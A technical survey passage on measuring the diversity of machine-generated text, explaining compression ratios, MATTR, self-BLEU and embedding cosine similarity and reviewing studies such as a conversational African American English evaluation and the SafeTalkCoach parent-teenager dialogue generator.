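To control for length, the researchers cut all summaries of an article down to the length of the shortest one. They didn't report MATTR for the shortened texts, but part-of-speech compression ratios separated the human texts from the model texts completely. On CNN/Daily Mail, the ratios were 5.18 to 5.25 for humans and 5.38 to 5.63 for models. On XSUM, they were 5.09 to 5.31 for humans and 5.43 to 5.74 for models. Ordinary compression was less reliable, because two models had slightly better ratios than the reference summaries on XSUM. Cutting texts also hides any repetition that comes late in a text, and adding a new model with shorter summaries means recalculating every score.

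Compression ratios also differed between texts that people wrote with and without a model's help, though the texts were about the same length, averaging 370 to 375 words. The part-of-speech compression ratio was 5.314 for people writing alone, 5.371 with GPT-3 and 5.462 with a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

The ordinary compression ratio correlated moderately to highly with most other scores based on repeated words and phrases, but only weakly with self-BLEU. Shaib and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both compression ratios, self-BLEU, and a count of long n-grams that recur across texts, always together with text length. Compression ratios are also faster to compute than scores that compare every pair of texts, which they estimated would take 48 to 800 hours for about 50,000 instructions.

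### Why the results point in opposite directions

Models had a higher MATTR than people in the study of essays but a lower one than journalists in the study of summaries. The age of the models can't fully explain this conflict, because GPT-4 was in both studies and showed the same reversal.

The choice of human writers probably matters more. Journalists write for a living and had about 50 words for a whole story, while the essay writers were paid volunteers with little reason to polish their text. The tasks also differ, since a summary has to keep to the names and terms of its article, while an essay about broad knowledge leaves the choice of words open. Genre affects spoken language as well. In *Lexical diversity as a predictor of genre in TV shows*, Akbary and Jarvis (2023) used measures of lexical diversity to predict which of four genres an episode belonged to, with about 91% accuracy.

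Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) provide better evidence in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, which tested the same six models on several tasks. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and have roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters. They measured lexical diversity by averaging distinct-1, distinct-2 and distinct-3 over random samples of 40,000 n-grams, to reduce the effect of text length. They did not use a moving average because it can miss repetition across outputs. They measured syntactic diversity by comparing the grammatical structure of pairs of sentences. In both columns, higher values mean more variety.

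| Task | Lexical, human | Lexical, models | Syntactic, human | Syntactic, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next utterance in a dialogue | 40.25 | 40.68 to 50.53 | 72.03 | 60.21 to 69.87 |
| News summary | 58.98 | 61.81 to 65.56 | 46.27 | 33.88 to 56.87 |
| Story | 59.04 | 52.28 to 56.90 | 65.35 | 52.58 to 58.12 |

The models used more varied words than people in dialogue and less varied words in stories, so the direction can change with the task alone. In news summaries, the models used more varied words than the human references, unlike in the study by Shaib and colleagues, which used different models and a different measure. A claim that models use more or less varied vocabulary than people is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the task, the human writers and the measure.

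In the dialogue task, each model read a conversation from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday dialogues, and wrote the last utterance. Guo and colleagues point out that DailyDialog was written for people learning English, which keeps its vocabulary simple, while the models often turned to more complex topics. A higher score than this reference therefore doesn't show that a model talks with as much variety as real speakers.

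All six models had lower syntactic diversity than the human references in both dialogue and stories, which fits the result for part-of-speech compression. In the story task, models trained to follow instructions had more varied vocabulary than their counterparts without that training, but less varied sentence structure. Measuring only vocabulary could therefore make this change look like a general gain in diversity.

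### Sampling temperature and stock phrases

Developers can also increase lexical diversity by raising the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less probable next word. At 0 the model always picks the most probable word, and at 1 it samples words according to its own probabilities. For *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave 13 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4.5, the first 500 words of English and Czech texts from many genres and had them continue each text. They calculated MATTR with a 100-word window.

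MATTR was at least as high at temperature 1 as at temperature 0 in every case except DeepSeek-V3 in Czech. Part of the difference may arise because some models occasionally repeated the same sentence or paragraph at temperature 0. Guo and colleagues also found more varied vocabulary at higher temperatures, but no consistent change in the variety of meaning. Raising the temperature therefore does little to help when dialogues all deal with the same problem.

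Several Anthropic models had a MATTR close to that of human texts at both temperatures. But a model can match human MATTR and still use the same phrases in text after text. The English continuations contain "a testament to the" 163 times per million words, while the human collection doesn't contain it. Models trained to follow instructions, from several companies, often use the phrase, while models without that training rarely or never do. Milička and colleagues suspect that it spread because companies train their models on text from other models.

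At that rate the phrase comes up about once in 6,100 words, so a window of 100 words will hardly ever contain it twice. In the generated Czech texts, "a to je to" ("and that is the") is even more frequent, at 346 times per million words, compared with 15 per million for the most frequent four-word phrase in the human Czech texts. About four-fifths of the Czech cases come from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which sometimes fell into loops. Loops lower MATTR because the repetitions are close together, but a stock phrase that appears once in each text leaves it almost unchanged.

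## Self-BLEU for repeated continuations of the same conversation

A stock phrase that appears once in every dialogue hardly affects MATTR, but it raises self-BLEU. Self-BLEU is based on BLEU, a machine translation score from 2002 that measures how much of a translation's wording also occurs in a human reference translation. Self-BLEU uses the other texts in the set as references, so a high score, which is good in translation, means repetition here.

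### How BLEU works

BLEU starts with n-gram precision, the share of a text's n-grams that also occur in the reference. In this example, dialogue A is the text and dialogue B is the reference. They differ in one word, which is "parcel" in one and "refund" in the other. Here each dialogue counts as one run of words, so n-grams can cross a change of speaker.

| n | n-grams in A | Also in B | Precision |
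|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 16 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 15 | 12 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 14 | 10 | 0.71 |

The single changed word breaks one 1-gram but four 4-grams, so precision falls as n rises.

BLEU also clips matches, counting an n-gram at most as often as it occurs in the reference. Dialogue A contains "i" three times and dialogue D contains it once, so BLEU counts only one of the three when D is the reference. Without clipping, a text that only repeated one word from the reference would have perfect 1-gram precision.

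The four precisions, p₁ to p₄, then go into a geometric mean:

BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

For A against B, the product of the precisions is 0.47, and its fourth root is 0.83.

BP is the brevity penalty, which stops short texts from scoring well just because they contain little that could fail to match. It is 1 if the text is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the text's length and r is the reference's. A five-word reply copied from a ten-word one has perfect precision, but its penalty is e^(−1), or 0.37. A and B are equally long, so their penalty is 1.

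BLEU uses a geometric mean, so one zero precision makes the whole score zero. A and C share only the word "you", so p₁ is 1/17, the other precisions are 0, and BLEU is 0. Smoothing avoids this by replacing zeros with small values. Adding 1 to the matches and totals for 2-grams and longer gives 0.06 for A against C, while replacing each zero count with 0.1 gives 0.01. In a set where most dialogues have little in common, the smoothing method can determine much of the average.

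A against D scores 0.61, so by BLEU the dialogue most similar to A is B and the least similar is C.

### Joint references and pairs

*Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (Nguyen, 2021) defines self-BLEU as the average BLEU of each text against all the others in the set. The others serve as joint references, so an n-gram matches if it occurs in any of them. In the set A, B, C, dialogues A and B each score 0.83 and C scores 0, so self-BLEU is 0.55.

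The alternative is to score every pair separately and average the results. The three dialogues form six pairs if each text in a pair takes a turn as the reference. Two pairs score 0.83 and four score 0, so the average is 0.28. Two programs can therefore report self-BLEU scores that differ by a factor of two for the same three dialogues.

The two versions also differ in what they measure. Scoring against joint references shows how much of a dialogue's wording appears elsewhere in the set, while scoring pairs shows how alike two dialogues typically are. If D joins the set, A's score against joint references rises from 0.83 to 0.98, because B contains A's opening and ending, D contains "my parcel is late", and the only one of A's n-grams missing from both is the 4-gram "parcel is late i". But A is not a near copy of D, and its highest score against any single dialogue remains 0.83.

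#### Why the score rises with set size

Each new text adds n-grams to the joint references and removes none, so it can raise the scores of the existing texts but not lower them, unless the brevity penalty changes.

Suppose 2% of a generator's dialogues contain a certain phrase. If one dialogue contains it, the probability that at least one of k other dialogues does too is 1 − 0.98^k. That is 2% for one other dialogue, 17% for nine and 63% for 49. In a set of 500, a match is almost certain, even though the generator is no more repetitive than in a small set. A larger set makes the average over pairs more precise but doesn't push it upwards.

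Large sets are also slow to score. Comparing each of N texts with all the others takes N(N − 1) comparisons, so ten times as many texts take about a hundred times as long. Fifty texts need 2,450 comparisons and 10,000 texts need almost 100 million. Nguyen notes that this makes self-BLEU impractical for large collections. Scoring random samples of a fixed size solves both problems, because it limits the work and keeps the number of references constant.

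#### Length and counting rules

Longer texts also put more n-grams into the joint references, so self-BLEU scores are hard to compare between generators with different average text lengths, even if their sets have the same number of texts.

Tokenization, the splitting of text into tokens, also affects self-BLEU. Suppose the four dialogues had punctuation and a program counted each mark as a token. A and C would then share a question mark and two full stops besides "you", and p₁ would rise from 1/17 to 4/20. Speaker labels such as "agent:" also raise p₁ because they occur in every dialogue.

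Self-BLEU is especially sensitive when texts are very short. The agent's lines in A and B are identical, so the agent gets a self-BLEU of 1 when agent and customer are scored separately. The customers' lines, "my parcel is late" and "my refund is late", score 0 without smoothing because they share no 3-gram, though most people would call them nearly the same sentence.

A self-BLEU score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of texts, their average length, the longest n-gram counted, the tokenization, the smoothing method, and whether each text was scored against all the others together or against one at a time.

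### Texygen and its critics

Self-BLEU comes from *Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018), a software platform for comparing text generators. Many generators at the time were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to tell generated text from real text and another learns to write text that fools it. GANs are prone to mode collapse, where the generator produces only a few very similar outputs. BLEU against human text can't detect this. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) points out that a generator that repeats a single sentence from the human texts would get a perfect score.

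Zhu and colleagues trained the generators on 10,000 image captions and scored their output with n-grams of up to four words:

| Generator | BLEU against human test captions | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood training | 0.305 | 0.583 |
| MaliGAN | 0.257 | 0.606 |
| SeqGAN | 0.294 | 0.670 |
| RankGAN | 0.264 | 0.762 |
| TextGAN | 0.277 | 0.804 |
| LeakGAN | 0.355 | 0.848 |

Plain likelihood training teaches a single network to predict the next word. LeakGAN's captions matched the human ones best, but they were also the most similar to each other, which the first column alone does not show.

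These values are not a standard for other studies. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) also reports scores for generated image captions, but its self-BLEU for LeakGAN is 0.66 instead of 0.848. The gap could be partly due to the number of sentences used, which *Texygen* does not state clearly. The human captions in the training data score 0.58, so a self-BLEU of that size is evidently normal for captions, which tend to describe similar scenes in similar words.

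#### One point on a curve

Caccia and colleagues object to ranking generators by one quality score and one diversity score. If one generator has better quality and the other more variety, the two scores don't show which is better, and changing the sampling temperature can reverse which generator has which advantage. Their plain language model always wrote the same sentence about a company's share price at temperature 0 and wrote incoherent sentences at 2.0.

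Their solution is to score each generator at many temperatures and compare the resulting curves. On news sentences, the plain model at a temperature of 0.8 had a BLEU of 0.51 and a self-BLEU of 0.59. LeakGAN had 0.44 and 0.67, so its sentences scored lower on quality and were less varied. Across temperatures, the plain model combined quality and variety better than every GAN they tested.

The curves can mislead because both BLEU and self-BLEU can give good scores to poor text. Caccia and colleagues found a temperature at which their model matched the BLEU of real news, but its sentences contained phrases such as "the decades and Senate of our assets". *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) gives an even simpler example, a model that chooses each word by looking only at the previous four. On a scale of 0 to 100, with n-grams of up to five words,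 the model had a BLEU of 20.67 and a self-BLEU of 19.73, while real news scored 20.73 on both. The model therefore appeared slightly more varied than real news, although its sentences were very poor. Since garbled text can have a low self-BLEU, a low score is reassuring only if someone has read a sample of the text.

#### Missing topics

In *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018) raise an objection that is more damaging for dialogue sets. They simulated mode collapse by sampling topic-labelled human sentences from fewer and fewer topics. Self-BLEU should have risen as topics disappeared, but it failed to detect the loss. Their variant of the score compares one sample with a second sample from the same source, which is close to using joint references.

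An embedding-based distance did rise sharply as topics disappeared, but it compared the samples with a complete set of topics, which people who generate dialogues don't always have.

In the same study, self-BLEU did detect narrow wording. Two GANs had self-BLEU scores of 0.34 and 0.45, and human raters gave their sentences 1.4 and 1.9 out of 5, respectively. An ordinary language model had a self-BLEU of 0.21 and a rating of 3.4. Self-BLEU therefore detects generators that recycle phrases, but a set of customer-service dialogues could lose every conversation about refunds without a noticeable change in the score.

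Researchers responded by keeping self-BLEU and adding other measures. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues kept reporting self-BLEU so readers could compare their results with earlier ones, and added an embedding distance. *ColdGANs* (2020) adopted the temperature curves. The curves address the objection about rankings, but they don't help with missing topics, because a score that fails to detect missing topics at one temperature will fail to detect them at every other.

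### Fifty continuations of each conversation

*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) uses self-BLEU to measure how much a model's replies vary when it continues the same conversation many times. African American English has its own grammatical rules, which let speakers leave out a form of "to be", for example, as in "she fun". The researchers wanted to know whether models pick up such features from a conversation and whether their replies fall into templates.

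They took 100 five-turn excerpts from recorded interviews. To get relaxed speech, they used only interviews by African American interviewers who knew the speaker well. They generated the next turn under three conditions: GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning (intermediate text a model produces before its answer), and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning. They generated 50 continuations of each excerpt per condition at temperature 1, for a total of 15,000. The instructions didn't mention dialect.

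The models also received a one-line summary of what the real speaker went on to say. In one summary, the speaker doesn't know how the family got its first home but recalls living in Bladensburg. The researchers included the summaries because they were interested in differences in wording, not content.

To calculate self-BLEU, they scored each continuation against the other 49 as joint references, then averaged the scores within each excerpt and across excerpts.

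| Condition | Self-BLEU | Standard deviation across excerpts | Continuations with a dialect feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.84 | 0.10 | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 0.82 | 0.13 | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | 0.71 | 0.15 | 7.1% |

De Timmerman and colleagues conclude that the 50 continuations share most of their n-grams. They warn that some of this overlap is unavoidable because all 50 follow the same summary. Almost every continuation in the example above will contain "Bladensburg", and probably "first home" too. With 49 joint references, even a fairly rare phrase is likely to appear in at least one of them. A score of 0.84 therefore doesn't mean that the continuations are near copies of each other, just as A's score of 0.98 didn't mean that it was a copy of D.

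These values can't be compared with a human score, because each real conversation continued only once. Asking 50 people to write the next turn from the same summary would provide a human score. The values also can't be compared with those from *Texygen*, which used different texts and an unknown number of references. The description of the score doesn't specify the longest n-gram, the smoothing or the tokenization.

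#### Differences between the conditions

All three conditions had the same excerpts, summaries and number of attempts, so the differences between their scores are more informative than the scores themselves. The clearest difference is between the two Gemini conditions. They use the same model and their turns averaged similar lengths, 16 and 18 words, but self-BLEU is 0.11 higher with reasoning. This difference is more than five times its standard error (the amount it would typically vary by chance), based on a rough calculation from the standard deviations. Reasoning probably made the continuations more alike, at least for this model.

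The difference in self-BLEU between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini with reasoning is only 0.02, about one standard error. Length alone might account for it. GPT-4.1 mini wrote longer turns, averaging 24 words, so its 49 references totaled nearly 1,200 words per excerpt, compared with 800 to 900 for Gemini. Gemini with reasoning has the slightly lower self-BLEU, although De Timmerman and colleagues describe it as the least diverse condition. The two are better treated as equal.

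Self-BLEU doesn't indicate how much dialect a model uses either. GPT-4.1 mini had the most repetitive continuations and also the most continuations with a dialect feature. All three conditions were far below the human speakers, who used at least one feature in 14% of the real next turns. The features were unevenly spread across excerpts. Gemini without reasoning used them in only 56 of the 100 excerpts and GPT-4.1 mini in 39, but in a handful of excerpts 46 to 49 of the 50 continuations had one. When a model does use a feature, it may be repeating the same phrase.

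A linguist also compared 200 pairs of continuations without knowing which model wrote them. With ties counted as half a win, GPT-4.1 mini won 76% of its comparisons with Gemini without reasoning and 72% of those with Gemini with reasoning. It could do this despite its high self-BLEU because the linguist saw only one continuation from each model at a time and couldn't notice that the other 49 were similar. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020) names diversity as a quality that human evaluation is poorly suited to judge. Length may also have influenced the results, since the longer turn won 72% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

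The results suggest that someone building a dialogue set would get little new wording from running the same prompt 50 times and would do better to add new situations. They don't measure how varied the dialogues would be across situations. Because the researchers averaged within excerpts, a model that gave similar replies to all 100 conversations would get the same score as one that adapted its wording to each.

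### Lower self-BLEU and useful variety in search queries

Lower self-BLEU is worthwhile only if the added variety is useful. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety* (Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues, 2026) tested this with search queries for a British car marketplace. The queries are single requests, not dialogues, but the study measured both self-BLEU and the benefit for training.

Six models turned lists of search filters, such as make, maximum price and mileage, into queries that a shopper might type. A plain prompt contained only the instruction to write a faithful query. Other prompts added a personality, suggestions for adjectives such as "reliable", a sentence form such as a question or a string of keywords, or a British demographic profile. Within each model, the lists of filters were the same for every prompt.

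For each prompt, the researchers then trained a smaller model to convert queries back into filters and tested it on 1,214 queries written by people. They measured its accuracy with F1 (out of 100), which combines the share of its filters that were right and the share of the right filters it found.

The self-BLEU values below are averages over the six models, calculated from the study's individual scores. The last column gives the number of types in samples of 100,000 tokens.

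| Prompt | Self-BLEU | F1 | Types per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.59 | 75.98 | 1,799 |
| Sentence form | 0.57 | 76.91 | 1,858 |
| Adjectives | 0.60 | 77.70 | 1,801 |
| Personality | 0.61 | 77.99 | 2,582 |
| Adjectives and sentence form | 0.56 | 78.55 | 1,839 |
| Personality and sentence form | 0.55 | 79.05 | 2,407 |
| Demographic profile | 0.60 | 79.19 | 2,615 |
| Personality and adjectives | 0.61 | 79.40 | 2,649 |
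| All except demographic profile | 0.55 | 79.62 | 2,612 |

Ventirozos and colleagues conclude that self-BLEU doesn't track F1. The prompt with the highest F1 has the lowest self-BLEU, but the prompt with the second-highest F1 has one of the highest self-BLEU scores. Across all nine prompts, the rank correlation between low self-BLEU and high F1 is only about 0.2. Adding a personality to the plain prompt raised F1 by 2 points even though it also slightly raised self-BLEU.

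The last column helps explain this. The personality prompt increased the vocabulary by more than 40%, but it also made queries longer and added "I" and "my" to many of them. Longer queries with more shared everyday phrases raise self-BLEU, which can hide the gain in vocabulary. The number of types in samples of equal length, which resembles a type-token ratio at fixed length, has a rank correlation of about 0.8 with F1, much higher than self-BLEU's. However, nine prompts built from the same few ingredients are too few to establish a rule, and the personality prompts may have helped for reasons other than vocabulary.

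Models also varied widely around the average. Adding a sentence form to the plain prompt lowered self-BLEU from 0.59 to 0.44 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.58 to 0.47 for Claude Opus 4.6. It barely changed for GPT-5.4 and rose from 0.52 to 0.65 for Qwen3. An instruction that makes one model more varied can make another more repetitive, so it needs testing again on each new model.

#### Variety from errors

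Some of the variety came from mistakes. Prompts for keywords or noun phrases made models drop small words such as "under" and "within". Real shoppers also drop these words, and the prompts brought the queries closer to real searches. But "under" distinguishes a maximum price from a minimum price, so a query without it may no longer match its filters.

The researchers examined 927 queries that every trained model had failed to convert correctly. A committee of three language models judged 37% of them unfaithful to their filters. The share was 28% for the personality prompt and 38% to 42% for the four prompts with a sentence form, which also had the four lowest self-BLEU scores. These shares apply only to the hardest queries, and the committee was too strict. One researcher checked 100 of the queries and found that only 60% of those the committee had flagged were unfaithful.

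An error in a generated dialogue can also make it look more varied. For example, if a customer is supposed to ask for a refund within 30 days and the model leaves out the deadline, the conversation may share fewer n-grams with the others. Ventirozos and colleagues recommend using self-BLEU to spot generators that recycle a few templates, and manually checking a sample for missing, added or reversed details.

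## Embedding similarity in simulated parent and teenager conversations

Self-BLEU treats dialogues A and C as unrelated, although both are about a late parcel. A good embedding model should place them close together.

### From a dialogue to one embedding

An embedding model computes a list of numbers for each token and combines these lists into one, often by averaging them. The simplest way to embed a dialogue is to give the model the whole text, if it fits within the input limit. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* lists a limit of 8,192 tokens for text-embedding-3-small, which is enough for most conversations. Multilingual E5, a free family of models from Microsoft, truncates its input to the first 512 tokens, so the end of a long dialogue doesn't affect the embedding.

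The alternative is to embed each sentence separately and average the embeddings. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, did this for texts of several sentences and gave more weight to sentences close to the average. Averaging avoids the length limit but ignores sentence order. A dialogue in which a teenager first refuses to talk and then opens up gets the same embedding as one with the same sentences in reverse.

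Dialogues A and D show a related risk. They differ only in the agent's last reply, so averaging the embeddings of each dialogue's three lines combines two identical embeddings with one that differs. Embedding the whole text will probably also place A and D close together, since most of both dialogues is about the same late parcel. But a test set needs differences like the refusal in D.

### Averaging over pairs

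For n dialogues with embeddings z₁ to zₙ, the mean pairwise cosine similarity is

S = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j

Many researchers report 1 − S instead, so that a higher score means more variety. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tests models on marketing ideas, uses this version. Identical texts score 0, and texts with embeddings at right angles score 1.

Suppose three dialogues have the embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). All three have length 1, so you can get the cosine for each pair by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. The cosines are 0.8, 0 and 0.6. Their mean, S, is 0.47, and the diversity score, 1 − S, is 0.53.

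*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) gives a faster way to calculate S, as (s·s − n)/(n(n − 1)), where s is the sum of all the embeddings after scaling each to length 1. Here s is (1.8, 1.6) and s·s is 5.8, so S is 2.8/6, or 0.47 again. A program can therefore score 10,000 dialogues by adding up 10,000 embeddings, whereas self-BLEU needs almost 100 million comparisons.

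An average can hide copies, though. If a set contains 100 dialogues with the embedding (1, 0) and 100 with (0, 1), its diversity score is 0.50. That is almost as high as the score for the three different dialogues, even though the set may contain only two distinct conversations. Listing the most similar pairs would reveal the copies.

### The narrow band of E5 similarities

Some embedding models give almost every pair of texts a high similarity. In Hugging Face's *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a user of multilingual E5 reports a similarity of 0.85 for "beautiful" and "wound", and 0.82 for "here" and the meaningless string "ajkshdk".

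The developers explain on the Hugging Face page *Multilingual-E5-base* that the model's similarities lie around 0.7 to 1.0, which they call "a known and expected behavior" of training with a low temperature of 0.01. They add that only the relative order of the scores matters in tasks such as search.

This temperature is a training setting, unrelated to the sampling temperature that controls a model's choice of words. During training, the embedding model has to pick out a text's true partner, such as the answer to a question, from many unrelated texts. The training program converts the cosines into a probability for the partner:

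p = e^(c⁺/τ) / (e^(c⁺/τ) + Σ e^(c⁻/τ))

Here c⁺ is the cosine with the partner, each c⁻ is the cosine with an unrelated text, and τ is the temperature. Dividing by a small τ magnifies small differences between cosines.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings*, trained their models on batches of about 32,000 text pairs. If all the unrelated texts in a batch had the same cosine, the partner's cosine would need to be only about 0.15 higher to get a probability of 99% at a temperature of 0.01. It would need to be 0.75 higher at 0.05, which the developers of another popular family of models give as their default in Hugging Face's *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*. E5 can therefore reach a low training loss with unrelated texts at 0.80 and partners at 0.95, and further training does little to push unrelated texts apart.

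For a search engine, the order of the similarity scores may be enough, but a diversity score averages their values. With E5, a set of unrelated dialogues could have a mean similarity of 0.8 and look repetitive.

Tacheny measured how much the cosine scale differs between models, using 1,379 sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. An E5 model gave 82.6% of the pairs a cosine of at least 0.8, compared with 17.5% for all-mpnet. Both models ranked the pairs in roughly the same order as people. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of about 0.2 for E5 and at least 0.7 for all-mpnet, on a scale from 0 to 1.

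A similarity score therefore needs a baseline from the same embedding model. Liu and Shu recommend reporting the average similarity of random pairs. For Reddit comments, they found baselines of 0.92, 0.52 and 0.11 with three models. The baseline also depends on the texts, since the model that gave 0.11 for Reddit comments gave 0.02 for Stack Exchange answers.

A baseline helps readers interpret embedding distances. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), answers from the same model to the same prompt had an average embedding distance of 0.101, compared with 0.895 for random pairs of answers from all prompts and models. The repeated answers were about 11% as far apart as the random pairs.

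Random pairs are a weak baseline for dialogues about a single subject, because some similarity is unavoidable. Human texts written for the same task are a better baseline. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compares model texts with human ones, using random samples that contain equal numbers of each. But hardly any human texts are available for private family conversations.

### How SafeTalkCoach generates conversations

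Tabarsi and colleagues built SafeTalkCoach, a generator that simulates conversations about safe sex, abstinence and consent. One language model plays the parent, another plays the teenager, and a third acts as a moderator that determines when the conversation ends.

Each dialogue starts from a scenario, a short description of an event that gives the parent a reason to speak. GPT-4o mini generated 425 scenarios, and the researchers derived another 74 from posts on Reddit and Stack Exchange. They also varied the parent's role and attitude, and the teenager's age, gender and willingness to talk. Before the dialogue begins, the parent model lists several plans in one answer, with a probability for each. This should make the plans more varied than if the model answered the same prompt repeatedly. The dataset has 1,495 dialogues, about three per scenario.

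Changing the situation is more promising for increasing diversity than rewording the prompt. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), answers to a reworded prompt were almost as similar to the original answers as the original answers were to one another, with a difference in cosine similarity of only 0.04.

The teenager's engagement also changes during the talk, on a scale from 0 to 3. After each remark by the parent, a model rates it for qualities such as open questions, empathy and hostility, and the program converts the ratings into a target, ê. The teenager's mean engagement, μ, then moves 30% of the way towards the target:

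μₜ = 0.7·μₜ₋₁ + 0.3·êₜ

A dismissive teenager's mean engagement starts at 0. If the parent's first two remarks each have a target of 2, the mean rises to 0.6 and then to 1.02. The program draws the actual engagement score at random around the mean, so a teenager may react differently to the same remark in another dialogue. A random upper limit on the mean keeps some teenagers reserved throughout. The moderator ends the talk if engagement stays at 0 for two turns, or if the teenager has understood a specific point and has no more questions.

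Tabarsi and colleagues compared SafeTalkCoach with five other ways of generating the talks, all using GPT-4o mini:

- Direct prompting asks for 15 dialogues in a single prompt.
- Procedural prompting asks for 15 openings and expands each one with a separate prompt.
- PSYDIAL is a Korean generator that originally varied how extraverted the speakers were. The researchers gave it their parent and teenager personas instead.
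- DiaSynth invents subtopics and personas before it writes the dialogues. The researchers limited it to six subtopics per topic because it wandered off the subject with more.
- Family Conversation Simulation (FCS) has two models play parent and child with few other controls.

### Embedding scores of the six sets

The researchers embedded about 750 dialogues from each generator with text-embedding-3-small and calculated 1 minus the mean pairwise cosine similarity. The dialogue lengths below come from the study's utterance counts and average utterance lengths.

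| Generator | Embedding diversity | Words per dialogue | Turns per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.41 | 48 | 5.0 |
| SafeTalkCoach | 0.30 | 237 | 6.9 |
| DiaSynth | 0.30 | 201 | 12.7 |
| Procedural prompting | 0.30 | 180 | 9.2 |
| FCS | 0.24 | 1,255 | 12.0 |
| PSYDIAL | 0.18 | 286 | 12.3 |

Direct prompting, the simplest method, has the highest score, even though its dialogues follow nearly identical interaction patterns. In the three examples that Tabarsi and colleagues print, the parent raises a general point about consent, the child responds briefly, and the parent offers advice or reassurance. The parent's points are about personal boundaries, how society talks about consent, and what to do under pressure.

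A 48-word dialogue contains little besides its main point, so changing that point can change the whole embedding. Direct prompting also produces 15 dialogues in one answer, so the model can avoid points it has already used. Length may also have affected the score directly, since Liu and Shu found that some embedding models give higher similarity scores to longer versions of the same texts.

Without a baseline, it is unclear whether 0.30 is high or low for conversations of this kind. *Embeddings similarity threshold*, a blog post, reports an average similarity of about 0.43 for the words "apple", "orange", "Facebook", "Jamaica" and "Australia" with OpenAI's newer embedding models and 0.85 with an older one. PSYDIAL's dialogues have an average similarity of 0.82, but comparing this with 0.43 doesn't establish that it is high, because single words are a poor baseline for whole conversations.

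The three topics also affect every score. If a set is split equally among them, about two-thirds of its pairs compare dialogues on different topics. The researchers chose those topics, so a score calculated within each topic would better measure the variety the generators produce.

### A language model as judge

Tabarsi and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini compare sets of dialogues from SafeTalkCoach with sets from other generators. In each comparison, the model saw the two sets in random order and rated each from 1 to 5 on the diversity of the situations that led to the talk, the parents' strategies, and the trajectories (how the talks unfolded and ended). The overall score is the average of the three ratings. The percentages imply 15 comparisons with each generator, and the rest were ties.

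| Compared with | SafeTalkCoach won | Other generator won | SafeTalkCoach's mean score | Other generator's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 100% | 0% | 4.67 | 2.47 |
| Procedural prompting | 87% | 7% | 4.40 | 3.07 |
| PSYDIAL | 93% | 0% | 4.53 | 2.73 |
| DiaSynth | 33% | 33% | 3.93 | 4.00 |
| FCS | 27% | 60% | 3.67 | 4.13 |

The judge reversed much of the ranking by embedding score. Direct prompting had the highest embedding score but lost every comparison with SafeTalkCoach on all three kinds of diversity. FCS had the second-lowest embedding score but beat SafeTalkCoach overall. PSYDIAL did badly on both the embedding score and the judge's comparisons.

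SafeTalkCoach's mean ranges from 3.67 to 4.67 depending on the generator it was compared with, so the judge was evidently rating each set relative to the other. The table therefore can't be used to rank the five other generators, which the judge never compared with one another. The result for FCS is also uncertain, because nine wins to four could easily happen by chance.

#### Dialogue length

Language models used as judges tend to prefer longer texts. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares spoken replies, model judges showed this preference more strongly than people did. GPT-5 mini was instructed not to favour longer conversations, but it may not have complied.

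Length could explain the two most extreme results, because SafeTalkCoach's dialogues are five times as long as those from direct prompting, and FCS's are five times as long as SafeTalkCoach's. But it can't explain the whole pattern, because PSYDIAL's dialogues are longer than SafeTalkCoach's and have almost twice as many turns, yet PSYDIAL won none of its 15 comparisons. DiaSynth's dialogues are slightly shorter than SafeTalkCoach's, and the two tied.

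Length can also affect the result even if the judge is unbiased. Five short turns leave no room for an argument followed by a reconciliation, so a conversation that short can unfold in fewer ways. Generating dialogues of equal length would show how much of direct prompting's poorer result comes from the method itself.

#### A test that suits SafeTalkCoach

The researchers designed both the winning generator, SafeTalkCoach, and the criteria used to judge it, and the two match closely. SafeTalkCoach uses scenarios to vary the situations, plans to vary the parents' approach, and engagement scores to vary the trajectories. The directly prompted model received only a topic and personas, so it had to generate any situation itself.

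The judge rated FCS above SafeTalkCoach and DiaSynth about equal to SafeTalkCoach, so it didn't simply favour SafeTalkCoach. GPT-4o mini wrote the dialogues in all six sets, so a preference for text from OpenAI's own models can't explain the differences either.

Removing parts of SafeTalkCoach allows a fairer comparison, because the rest of the generator stays the same. The researchers generated 120 dialogues for each version and used the same judge. The full system beat the version without scenarios by 83% to 8%, the version without the engagement score by 75% to 25%, and the version without the planning step by 50% to 17%. Judging by these percentages, each test probably had only about 12 comparisons, so the evidence for scenarios is much stronger than for planning.

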